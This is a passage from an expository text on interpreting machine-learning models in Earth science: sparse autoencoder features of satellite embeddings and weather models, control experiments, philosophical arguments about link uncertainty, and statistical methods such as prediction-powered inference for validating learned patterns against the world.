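Attribution maps and importance scores relate a network's inputs to its predictions. Researchers can also examine the intermediate values the network computes, which summarise the inputs before it makes a prediction. This is increasingly necessary because many modellers now download an embedding, a summary of each place produced by somebody else's network, and fit only a small model to it. Retraining the small model from different random seeds does not change the features in the embedding.

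### Two ready-made summaries of the land surface

Google's AlphaEarth, introduced in *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025), describes every ten-metre pixel of land with 64 numbers a year, while Tessera uses 128. The old-growth forest study described earlier used both models. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) explains how they learn.

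AlphaEarth treats a year of satellite images as a kind of video and compresses it into one vector, or embedding, per pixel. During training, other networks had to reconstruct many kinds of data from that vector, including optical and radar images, laser measurements, surface temperature, climate records, elevation and label maps, so the vector had to carry some information about all of them. But Google produced the published embeddings by giving the trained model only optical and radar images. Each embedding also depends partly on the surrounding pixels.

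Tessera processes each pixel separately. Its developers drew two random subsets of the year's cloud-free dates and trained the network to give both subsets nearly the same embedding, while keeping the embedding's 128 numbers uncorrelated. The embedding therefore keeps what two partial records of the same year have in common.

Neither procedure was designed for a particular map, so nobody chose the features for the user's purpose. For example, *Subsurface Property Mapping using Google AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) used AlphaEarth to estimate underground temperatures. It describes the embedding as a mixture of surface signs of geology, vegetation, water, land use and climate. A model fitted to that mixture might base its temperature predictions partly on where people farm.

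An embedding can also lack information the user needs. In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) compared Tessera and AlphaEarth on the same events. After small wildfires in the southeastern United States, the difference between burned and unburned land in Tessera was typically 1.56 times its largest value before the fire. In AlphaEarth the ratio was 1.09, so the fires barely showed. However, corn and soy were more than twice as far apart in AlphaEarth as in Tessera. Young and Keshav, who helped to develop Tessera, suggest that AlphaEarth smooths over brief events because it models each place as changing continuously through time. They acknowledge that two products are too few to establish this.

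### What single dimensions correspond to

The simplest way to interpret an embedding is to compare each of its numbers, or dimensions, with maps of known quantities. Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, did this for 26 environmental variables, using rank correlations, random forests and a transformer network on 12.1 million samples from the contiguous United States. The strongest pairings of dimension and variable were the same in all three methods. Dimension A57, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with annual precipitation. All 64 dimensions together predicted 12 of the variables with an R² above 0.90, and testing on separate blocks of land lowered R² by only 0.017 on average.

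This is good evidence that the embedding contains environmental information, but some of that information was bound to be there because AlphaEarth was trained to reconstruct climate and elevation data. The labels given to single dimensions are less certain. Wet parts of the United States also tend to be green, so "precipitation" may be only one of several labels that fit A57. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) found that on farmland, A38 was the dimension most strongly correlated with both moisture (−0.72) and an index of bare soil (0.68). The study recovered most yearly averages well, with R² values of 0.85 to 0.93, but recovered the date of peak greenness poorly (0.23).

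In *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026) related the dimensions to land cover instead. In more than 130,000 runs, they trained tree-based models to separate one of 11 land-cover classes from the others within a randomly chosen area. They then retrained each model on only its most important dimensions. Models for water reached 98% of their full performance with two dimensions, while models for shrubland needed 12. They called a dimension a specialist if only one class needed it.

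They interpreted the other dimensions afterwards by looking for something the classes had in common. They labelled a dimension used for both built-up land and moss or lichen "sparse vegetation over bright surfaces". The label is plausible, but 11 classes form 55 pairs, and an inventive ecologist could probably find a shared trait for most of them.

A label that holds across a whole country can also fail within a single valley. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) fitted linear models that predict a property from all 64 numbers in the embedding, once for the whole country and once for each of 500 small neighbourhoods. Each model's coefficients form a direction in the embedding. The average cosine between local and national directions was 0.14 for precipitation and 0.36 for elevation, where identical directions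 would give 1 and random directions about 0.10. Some of this difference is unsurprising because rainfall hardly varies within a small neighbourhood, but it means that the national label does little to explain why two nearby hills have different embeddings.

The two ends of a dimension may represent unrelated things. Young and Keshav examined one Tessera dimension in part of Iowa and found that 93% of the pixels with the lowest 2% of values were corn, while 68% of those with the highest 2% were developed land.

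### How a sparse autoencoder works

An embedding may have to represent hundreds of surface conditions with 64 numbers. It can do this if each condition corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of the 64 numbers, and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such directions. It rewrites each embedding e as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list:

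z = S(We + c)

ê = Dz + b

The matrix W and the constants c give every feature a score, and S keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the columns together are called the dictionary. The reconstruction ê is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation in z, plus a constant vector b. Training adjusts W, c, D and b to minimize the squared error ‖e − ê‖².

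Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). In this simplified example, which leaves out the constants, a feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the embedding, and only the feature with the highest score stays active. For a pixel with the embedding (0.5, 1), the scores are 0.5, 1, 1.1 and −0.5, so the third feature stays active. The reconstruction is 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.66, 0.88), with a squared error of 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.04.

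A second pixel has the embedding (−0.8, 0.1). Its highest score is 0.8, for the fourth feature, and its reconstruction is (−0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. The two pixels have opposite signs in the first dimension, like the corn and the developed land in Iowa, but they now activate different features, so we can examine each one separately.

Benson and colleagues used dictionaries of 1,024 features for AlphaEarth, with about 16 active per pixel. Because so few can be active at once, each feature has to be useful for some recurring pattern. But training rewards a feature only for helping to reconstruct embeddings, whether or not it has a meaning.

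### A control with a random dictionary

To see what the features represent, Benson and colleagues compared them with 14 published maps of things such as land cover, soils, landforms and roads. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups and counted a feature as matching a group if its activation alone could distinguish pixels in one of the group's classes from other pixels with an AUC of at least 0.65.

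Of the 672 AlphaEarth features that separated any class better than chance, 8% matched one group and 80% matched none, whereas half of the raw dimensions matched 12 or more. These figures do not necessarily mean that training had untangled the embedding into separate concepts.

The team then repeated the analysis with a dictionary of fixed random directions, training only the encoder (W and c). This control serves the same purpose as randomising a network's weights to test an attribution method. In the control, 89% of the features matched at most one group.

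The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of cropland pixels and nowhere else. A cropland pixel then outranks a pixel of another kind with probability p and otherwise ties with it, and a tie counts as half, so

AUC = p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

To reach 0.65, the feature must be active on at least 30% of cropland. An average feature is active on 16 of every 1,024 pixels, or 1.6%, so most features will match nothing, regardless of their directions. The count can also miss good features. For example, a feature that marked rice fields without error would match nothing if rice made up a fifth of the cropland and no map had a rice class.

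| Measure on AlphaEarth | Raw dimensions | Random dictionary | Trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of concept groups matched | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Median distance over which a feature varies | 1,240 km | 23 km | 20–33 km |
| Variance unexplained with 16 numbers per pixel | 67.5% | 22% | 2.7% |

Training did improve the reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained. On Tessera, it reduced the unexplained variance from 47% to 8.4%. The trained dictionary therefore describes the embedding much more faithfully, but this doesn't show that each of its features means something. The trained features also covered slightly more of the individual map classes (140 of 159, compared with 129), although each figure comes from a single training run.

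The features that contribute most to the reconstruction may be the least interesting. Six of them accounted for 40% of the total squared activation, and they mainly encoded which part of the world a pixel was in. This probably follows from the training objective, since 91% of the variance in AlphaEarth lies between patches of land 640 metres wide. Like the paintings that predicted species ranges, such features could help a model recognise places without being given coordinates.

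Benson and colleagues tried two applications. In the first, they picked three features that were active mainly on woody vegetation and asked whether the features marked different types of it. Of the 2,000 patches where one of the features was most active, 80% had a tropical rainforest climate. But random compact groups of forest patches matched maps of climate and vegetation about as well as the features did, so the features may only separate regions.

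In the second application, Benson and colleagues calculated the area of applicability from distances between sparse codes (the vectors z) instead of raw embeddings. For a model of canopy height, the method ranked prediction errors better in 77 of 88 transfer tests on AlphaEarth, but an untrained random sparse code gave about the same gain. The method did not help for elevation. Benson and colleagues conclude that neither application is reliable enough for practical use.

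### Testing features against dated events

Young and Keshav used timing to identify features that represent fire, which should become active on burned land only after the fire. For the 2021 Dixie Fire in California, they calculated each feature's average activation on burned pixels minus its average on nearby unburned pixels, year by year. They kept features for which this difference was large in the year after the fire, small in every earlier year, and much smaller again by the third year. Of 1,024 Tessera features, 32 met these criteria, and the team treated them as a family.

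They selected families in the same way for 14 combinations of region and disturbance, including storms, landslides and forest clearing, and tested them on events not used for selection. The families gave the expected date for 85% of these events. For fires in the western United States, they did so for 89%, compared with 14% for random feature sets of the same size.

This is much stronger evidence than a match with a static map, because the activation changes while the place stays the same, which could not happen if the feature only identified the location. Crops gave a similar result. In fields in one part of Iowa that grew corn in 2020 and soy in 2021, the corn feature was active on 82% of the pixels in the first year and 5% in the second.

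The team also subtracted the fire family's contribution from the embeddings and retested a linear classifier trained to find burned land. Its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Removing 32 random features instead had almost no effect, and removing the fire family did not affect classifiers for other properties, such as the direction a slope faces. The burned-land classifier therefore relied largely on the fire family. However, the random features came from the same trained dictionary, so this control does not show whether a frozen random dictionary would also contain a fire family.

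The features reflected what had happened to the surface, but not why. They separated wildfires from the milder fires that land managers set. But storm damage, bark beetles and logging all remove the canopy abruptly, and the families for these three causes shared most of their features. Even the features found in only one of these families responded equally to all three causes.

### Changing a feature inside a weather model

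Researchers can remove a feature from an embedding and see how a classifier performs without it. In a forecasting network, they can change a feature partway through the calculation and let the network finish its forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) did this with GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 internal layers, using weather records from 1979 to 2019.

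They found features that resembled tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers, rainfall belts, daily heating and the extent of sea ice. The method of matching features to phenomena varied. For cyclones, they tested how well each feature's activation alone predicted the areas that people had marked as storms on maps. The best feature, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 would mean finding every marked point with no false alarms. The best single number in the original layer scored 0.01.

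The match with sea ice is weaker. GraphCast has no sea ice among its inputs or outputs, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables. They describe the relationship only as a correlation. Many things in the Arctic rise and fall once a year, so a better test would be whether the feature is unusually weak in years with unusually little ice.

The same analysis of a copy of GraphCast with random weights also produced features with daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data have these cycles. But the copy's features mostly marked particular regions and resembled weather patterns much less than the trained network's did. Some of the trained network's features followed the grid on which it performs its calculations. These features are real properties of the network but correspond to nothing in the atmosphere.

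To test the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its activation by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. They left everything else in the layer unchanged, including the part the autoencoder could not reconstruct. Higher activation made the storm stronger and lower activation made it weaker. The storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land, except at the largest increase, when it grew out of control.

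They then checked whether the altered storms still obeyed physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pressure force should approximately balance the effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed around it, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. The balance held for moderate changes, so wind and pressure had changed together as they would in a real storm. The feature is therefore unlikely to respond only to a superficial sign of a hurricane, although MacMillan and Ouellette note that GraphCast's later layers may simply have repaired the disturbance.

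In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) studied a smaller weather model, SONNY, using KAN-SAE, a sparse autoencoder variant in which each feature learns its own response curve. Cheon counted 975 of KAN-SAE's 1,024 features as in use, compared with 566 for a standard version, but used different criteria for the two counts. KAN-SAE also reconstructed the layer slightly less well. One feature, F590, was most active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. Another peaked in the western Pacific during Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018.

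A match with a single event is weak evidence. With 975 features and about 50 test days, nearly 20 features on average would peak on any one day, and a few of those could easily be in the right region. The intervention is more informative. Adding F590's direction to the network's internal numbers warmed the next day's forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 degrees on average, and by more than three degrees in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. But Cheon tried this only on five days of the same heatwave. Repeating it in ordinary weather, and with random directions of the same length, would show whether the warming is specific to F590.

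### When a feature matches nothing

All these studies name features by comparing them with something people already know, such as a land-cover map, a fire record or a storm track. This works poorly for the features that would matter most to someone studying an unknown process. A feature that matches no map may represent a condition nobody has mapped, a mixture of several conditions, or noise. In Benson and colleagues' analysis, 80% of the features were unmatched, and the random dictionary shows that most of them would have been unmatched anyway.

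Retraining the autoencoder from new random seeds is a good first test for noise because it takes little compute. When Young and Keshav did this five times, individual features often changed, with a typical cosine similarity of only 0.63 between a feature and its closest counterpart in another run, but the average directions of the fire families were nearly identical (0.93 to 0.96). An unnamed feature that does not recur may still belong to a group that does, and the modeller could look for such groups among features that are active in the same places. GraphCast's grid features would probably recur in every run, so the modeller could also analyse a copy of the network with random weights. A pattern that appears there too doesn't come from anything the network learned.

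Even if the feature recurs, it may only mark a region. One test is to compare it with random compact regions of the same size, as Benson and colleagues did for woody vegetation. A more demanding test is to find places where the feature's activation changed from one year to the next and check whether anything on the ground changed too.

Detecting a mixture requires looking at more than the strongest activations. Observers who do not know the activations could describe sites from several regions and several levels of activation. If the sites with the strongest activations are all salt flats and those with weaker activations are greenhouses, the feature is a mixture. Training a larger dictionary may split the mixture into its parts, but it can also split a genuine concept, so a split alone does not show that the original feature was a mixture.

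A discovery should predict data that weren't used to make it. Young and Keshav's search for early warnings is a good example. They looked for features that became more active in the years before a disturbance, which might have shown that forests were already weakening, and then tested the candidates on other events. The effect was small and its confidence interval included zero, so they reported no early warning signal. Testing on other events is essential when there are many candidates. Even if none of some 540 unmatched features meant anything, testing them at the 1% level would produce about five false discoveries.

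Suppose an unnamed feature is active in only one of the two valleys described earlier, the one that loggers had thinned 40 years before. In other valleys with similar slopes and climate, foresters could measure randomly chosen plots where the feature is active and where it is not. If the active plots consistently held less biomass, the feature would correspond to a real difference between forests that the existing maps had missed. This would not show that logging caused the difference, since storms and beetles can leave nearly the same traces in a forest.

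## Moving from a learned pattern to a claim about the world

A network learns which quantities vary together in its training data. Researchers need evidence from outside the network to determine causes, for example whether loggers or storms thinned a forest. Philosophers disagree about whether researchers must also understand the network before using it to explain anything.

### Sullivan's argument about link uncertainty

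Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty limits understanding more than opacity does. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. A model can have this problem even if everyone understands how it works.

Sullivan's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which uses a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. The model showed that mild preferences could segregate a city, but even a closer reading of its rules would not have shown that they had done so anywhere, because institutional racism could produce the same map. Limited evidence for a link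 between these preferences and real segregation came only many years later, when researchers tested the model against data on where people prefer to live.

Sullivan then compares three about equally opaque networks. One recognises melanoma in photographs of skin, and its link to the disease is strong because dermatologists already diagnose melanoma from its appearance. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for that at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests carried little information. This suggests that the network's predictions depend partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

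The last network inferred sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for the theory that prenatal hormones influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, so its accuracy was very weak evidence for the theory.

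### Testing the argument where no theory exists

One objection is that understanding a network and establishing its link to the world are not separate tasks. A network may predict well because of a coincidence in its dataset, and finding out which features it relies on helps researchers learn about both the network and its link to the world. Sullivan accepts that researchers need a rough idea of what a network uses, and thinks attribution maps can provide it. The tests described earlier suggest that this is optimistic, since some popular attribution methods produce maps that barely depend on what a network has learned.

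Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to the comparison with Schelling's model because a trained network, unlike Schelling's coins, is already grounded in data. Researchers instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the network has learned, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. On this view, a network resembles a phenomenological model, which describes observations without explaining them, like the empirical law for how quickly aftershocks die away. This seems a better description of most spatial networks. The French plant network, for example, was fitted to real records, so nobody doubts that it has some connection to real plants.

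McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that when a model has many inputs that stand in for the real causes, many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data. This resembles the earlier point about Rashomon sets.

The aftershock dispute supports Sullivan, because even a formula that anyone could read did not settle whether stress or distance was responsible.

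The argument leaves out how opacity affects the work needed to reduce link uncertainty. The plant network has 77 input layers, so an ecologist who knew nothing about how it worked would have 77 possible drivers and 2,926 possible pairs to investigate, too many to test in field experiments. A reasonably faithful explanation that reduced the list to five would make the work feasible. The work is greatest when there is no theory to narrow the search. The melanoma researchers did not have this problem because dermatologists already knew what to look at.

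Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does little harm when a network only suggests what to investigate, but matters when researchers present the network's output as a finding. In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to an algebraic quantity called its signature. A network predicted the signature from geometric measurements with an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.25 by chance, and an attribution method singled out three of the measurements. The mathematicians' first conjecture about these three failed on specially constructed knots, but they revised it and found a proof that does not depend on the network.

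Duede treats the aftershock network as a similar success, but this is harder to accept. The mathematicians had a proof, whereas the only evidence for the stress quantities was that they matched the network and predicted aftershocks accurately, and distance and slip predicted them at least as well. Without a proof, an empirical scientist needs some other way to confirm a claim drawn from a network.

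### How much a result should count

Outside evidence supports a mechanism to the extent that the same result would have been unlikely under a rival explanation. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(result if the mechanism is right) / P(result if the rival is right)

Suppose a forester thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed mechanism is right. The network's response to rainfall has the expected sign, which would happen 95% of the time if the mechanism were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong. This raises the probability only to 25%. A field experiment then gives a result that had an 80% chance of occurring if the mechanism were right and a 5% chance if it were wrong. That result alone would raise the probability from 20% to 80%.

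These figures are invented, and nobody can list every rival explanation for a poorly understood process. But the calculation shows why evidence that is easy to collect often does little to change how plausible a claim is, and why experiments usually rank first as evidence.

### Experiments and natural experiments

An experiment changes the suspected driver and leaves other causes alone or balances them by random assignment. This breaks the correlations that make a confounded predictor look important. Raleigh, Healy and Bredehoeft (1976) reported such an experiment on earthquakes at the Rangely oil field in Colorado. They used laboratory measurements of friction and a measurement of stress in the rock to calculate that earthquakes should occur when the fluid pressure in the fault zone exceeded about 257 bars. They then raised the pressure by pumping water into the wells and lowered it by drawing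 water out, and the number of earthquakes rose and fell with the pressure.

The Rangely experiment was more convincing than any correlation between injection and earthquakes could have been, because oil companies do not choose their wells at random. It established what fluid pressure does at Rangely, but someone claiming that fluid pressure determines where aftershocks occur in general would still have to show that pressures change in the same way after natural mainshocks.

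Researchers usually cannot experiment on a whole landscape. A natural experiment uses a change that happened for unrelated reasons. Take the network that maps a rare tree partly from distance to roads, perhaps because vehicles carry the seeds or perhaps because botanists park nearby. Suppose a county closes some roads after a budget cut. Botanists who search all the roadsides equally thoroughly find that seedlings fall from 12 to 5 per kilometre along the closed roads, and from 11 to 10 along roads that stayed open. The estimated effect of closure is

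(5 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −6 seedlings per kilometre

Subtracting the change on the open roads removes the effect of anything that influenced both kinds of road, such as a dry year. The estimate relies on the assumption that, without the closures, the number of seedlings would have changed by the same amount on both. That would be wrong if, for example, the county chose to close roads that already had little traffic and declining roadside vegetation. Counts from several years before the closures would help show whether the two groups had been changing in parallel.

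### Forecasts registered in advance

A registered forecast is a prediction that researchers deposit before the outcome occurs, so nobody can choose the test region, the explanation or the score to suit the result. Seismologists organised a large test of this kind for California. Participants submitted the probability that each of 7,682 cells would have an earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or more between 2006 and 2010. Six participants submitted nine complete forecasts.

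Thirty-one such earthquakes occurred, in 22 of the cells. One was the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010, and 16 others were associated with it, so five years of waiting produced only about 15 separate events to compare with the forecasts. Testing a map of rare events properly in this way can take decades.

Registering a forecast prevents only some errors. A forecast based on a confounded predictor can succeed every year as long as the confounding continues, as it did in the earlier example of loggers avoiding steep slopes. A forecast is much more informative about mechanism when the rival explanations would lead to different outcomes. For the plant whose range might depend on temperature or elevation, an ecologist could register each model's map before a run of warm summers.

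### Regions where the predictors come apart

If waiting is impractical, a modeller can look for an existing region in which the candidate drivers have a different correlation. The gain can be large. Suppose temperature and elevation are both standardised, so each has a variance of 1, and one model predicts the plant's abundance from coolness and another from elevation. If the correlation between coolness and elevation is ρ, the average squared difference between the two predictions is

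D = 2(1 − ρ)

If coolness is the true driver and the unexplained variation has a variance of σ², it takes roughly 8 + 16σ²/D independent sites to show, at about two standard errors, whether the elevation model predicts better or worse. With σ² = 1, that is 408 sites in the original region, where the correlation is 0.98, but only 24 in a region where the correlation is 0.5.

The result can be ambiguous if the coolness model fails too. The plant may depend on coolness only where the soil is wet, or a missing predictor may have changed along with the correlation. A success is easier to interpret than a failure, especially if the modeller chose the region because the rival models disagreed there rather than for convenience.

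Researchers have run similar tests on weather models, over time instead of space. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) reports that AI models did worse than traditional ones in a comparison across thousands of record-breaking hot, cold and windy events. Such events lie outside the training data almost by definition. In *Hierarchical testing of a hybrid machine learning‐physics global atmosphere model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for air movement with learned components, under uniform warming. Its global average response resembled those of physics-based models. The two tests differ too much to compare the models directly, but they show that a model's accuracy in familiar conditions is a poor guide to its response to new ones.

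### Agreement with partial physical knowledge

Meteorologists can check how a network's forecasts depend on its inputs, as well as the forecasts themselves, because they have an adjoint for some physical models. An adjoint works backwards from a forecast quantity, such as a storm's wind energy, and calculates how much a small change in each starting value would alter it. Backpropagation does the same for a network, so the two sets of sensitivities should match if the network has learned the right physics.

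The Xynthia comparison mentioned earlier is by Baño-Medina and colleagues, who studied a storm that struck western Europe in February 2010. According to CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), they calculated how kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on moisture, temperature and wind 36 hours earlier. The AI model's patterns agreed with those from a physical adjoint, and the responses were similar in size when the researchers scaled the changes to the actual uncertainty in the starting conditions. The AI sensitivities were smoother than the physical ones, as Higgs and colleagues note, and one storm is a small sample. Still, a network that had learned only superficial associations would probably not have been most sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture.

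Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) got much less reassuring results from GraphCast in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. They changed the wind at one point in the jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. A wave spread downstream in both GraphCast and the physical model, though over different distances. A strong disturbance also remained at the original point in GraphCast, but not in the physical model. They then traced the temperature at one point back to the earlier conditions that influenced it. In GraphCast, it depended only on the earlier temperature at that same point, while in the physical model it depended on temperatures upstream. The tenfold overstatement of moisture effects mentioned earlier comes from the same comparison.

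Two independent ways of computing GraphCast's sensitivities agreed to 15 digits, so the calculation itself was not at fault. The disturbance may linger because GraphCast predicts a change and adds it to the current state. A disturbance then stays in place unless the learned change cancels it, and training on forecast errors may not make that cancellation very precise.

The physical reference is also incomplete, because the adjoint that Tian and colleagues used leaves out convection and other processes smaller than the grid. GraphCast's sensitivities include these processes implicitly, and moisture strongly affects convection, so some of GraphCast's extra response to moisture might be real. A factor of ten is still hard to explain this way, particularly because the team chose some test cases to limit the influence of these processes.

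The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different networks and because adding up a storm's energy over a wide area averages out noise that is obvious at a single point. Specialists still disagree about how far to trust such sensitivities. Slides by Doyle from a 2026 meeting at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, describe GraphCast's sensitivities as dynamically consistent for ten days or more. Slides by Penny, also at ECMWF, describe the sensitivities of neural networks in general as often "spiky" and unphysical.

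Good forecasts do not establish that a model's learned pattern exists in the world, as the Lorenz-63 study also found. Higgs and colleagues cite Vonich and Hakim (2026), who used GraphCast's sensitivities to adjust its starting conditions and cut its ten-day forecast errors by 86%. The adjustments may have corrected mistakes in the weather records or compensated for flaws in GraphCast. The first explanation would be much more likely if the same adjustments improved forecasts from an unrelated physical model.

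### What remains when the equations are missing

An adjoint requires equations for how every quantity affects the others, so nobody can write one for an unknown process. A second network cannot replace the adjoint as a check, because two networks trained on the same records may share the same errors.

Researchers usually know some constraints on even a poorly understood process, and these can rule out a model. Biomass cannot be negative, a plant cannot colonise a valley faster than its seeds can travel, and an aftershock cannot affect the mainshock before it. If a network predicts that a tree's range will advance 40 kilometres in ten years, but the seeds rarely travel more than 100 metres in a generation of 20 years, the network or the account of how seeds travel is wrong.

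Passing such checks is weaker evidence, because many wrong mechanisms would pass them too. The temperature model and the elevation model both keep abundance positive and respect the limits of seed dispersal. Known constraints also tend to concern the parts of a process that scientists already understand, so they are least useful for testing the part that a network was supposed to reveal.

Researchers can sometimes build an artificial version of the problem instead. One study used a network to connect satellite signals with a land model, but this did not reliably improve estimates of soil moisture near the surface. *On the Importance of the Jacobian of a DNN Observation Operator* (2026) then used a synthetic experiment to test whether such networks reproduce physically consistent sensitivities. As with the synthetic tests of attribution methods, success would not show that real soil follows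 the same rules.

### A hypothesis that disagreed with accepted equations

Agreement with existing knowledge is also the wrong standard if the knowledge is mistaken. In 2025, Rugenstein, Van Loon and Barnes trained convolutional networks to predict the balance of radiation at the top of the atmosphere from maps of surface temperature. They then used explanation methods to see which regions mattered, and found geographical dependencies that disagreed with the equations commonly used for this relationship. The simplest of these is

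N = F − λT

N is the net energy entering the Earth system, F is the push from greenhouse gases and other outside influences, T is the change in global average temperature, and λ is a constant. According to this equation, a degree of global warming has the same effect on radiation wherever the warming is concentrated.

The networks had learned from natural climate fluctuations, yet they also predicted the radiation response to externally forced warming. This was a demanding test because forced warming has a different spatial pattern. The result supports the idea that the networks had learned something more general than the correlations in their training data. But it tests only their predictions, so the regions in the explanations could still be wrong in the ways described in the section on attribution.

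Physical climate models allow a more direct test. Modellers can warm one patch of ocean at a time, leave the rest unchanged and record how the radiation responds. Such experiments had already shown that the location of warming matters. For example, warming in the western tropical Pacific tends to increase the energy lost to space, partly by producing more low cloud elsewhere. A sceptic could therefore reasonably ask what the networks had added. Warming the specific regions that the explanations highlighted would answer that question, at least for the simulated atmosphere. Satellites have measured Earth's actual radiation balance continuously only since about 2000, so there are few years of observations in which to compare warming patterns.

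### When a predicted map becomes data

Many of these tests require a variable's values over a large area, and researchers often take them from a map that another network predicted. If they treat the predictions as measurements, the map's errors become errors in their conclusions.

Suppose forest reserves hold 300 tonnes of biomass per hectare on average, and comparable land outside holds 200. Satellite signals saturate in dense forest, so the map shows 270 and 220. An analyst who compares the map's averages finds a difference of 50 tonnes, half the real one. With a million cells, the calculated uncertainty will be tiny, and the wrong answer will look very precise. More generally, if Y is the true value, f is the prediction and X is the variable of interest, then in a simple regression

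slope of Y on X = slope of f on X + slope of (Y − f) on X

An analyst who uses only the map leaves out the last term. This is harmless only if the map's errors are unrelated to X, and the map's overall accuracy can't establish that. The analysis can also be circular. If the network used elevation to predict biomass, regressing the predicted biomass on elevation partly recovers the relationship the network used to make its predictions.

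Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects such errors with a small measured sample. To estimate a mean, it adds the average error in the sample to the average of the whole map:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

The first sum covers all N cells of the map, and the second covers the n cells where someone has measured the true value y. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

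Suppose the map has a million cells, with an average predicted biomass of 240 tonnes. Foresters measure 100 randomly chosen plots, and their measurements average 20 tonnes below the predictions. The corrected estimate is 240 − 20 = 220 tonnes. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 40 tonnes, the standard error of the estimate is about 40/√100 = 4 tonnes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 212 to 228 tonnes. If biomass itself has a standard deviation of 80 tonnes, the plots alone would give a standard error of 8 tonnes, and the foresters would need 300 more plots to reduce it to 4.

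The correction works even when the map is inaccurate, but a poor map gives a wider interval. If the map's errors vary more than biomass does, the interval is wider than one from the plots alone. A later version avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a factor, estimated from the sample, that falls towards zero when the map is uninformative.

The same approach works for a regression. The analyst fits the slope to the predictions over the whole map, then adds the sample's slope for measured values minus its slope for predicted values. If the map shows 50 tonnes more in the reserves, and the difference in the sampled plots is 96 tonnes using measured values and 47 using predicted values, the corrected estimate is 50 + (96 − 47) = 99 tonnes. In 2024, Lu and colleagues applied the method to regressions based on satellite maps and reported gains equivalent to up to a 17-fold increase in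 the number of measurements.

These results depend on how people choose the plots. The basic version requires a random sample of plots from the mapped area, none of which the network trained on. If the foresters had stayed close to roads, where the map's average error might be −5 instead of −20, they would have estimated 235 tonnes and reported an interval that excluded the true value. In 2025, Kluger and colleagues extended the method to weighted, stratified and clustered samples, and to regressions where the predicted variable is an outcome or an explanatory variable. Their confidence intervals still require a known sampling design, so they aren't valid for plots that volunteers chose for reasons nobody recorded.

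Clustering also reduces precision. If the 100 plots form 20 clusters of five, and errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3) and the standard error rises from 4 to about 6.9. Kluger and colleagues account for this by resampling whole clusters.

Even a perfectly corrected slope describes only an association. If governments created the reserves on land that was too steep to log, most of the 99 tonnes might have been there before anyone protected the forest. Biomass records from before then might show whether it was.
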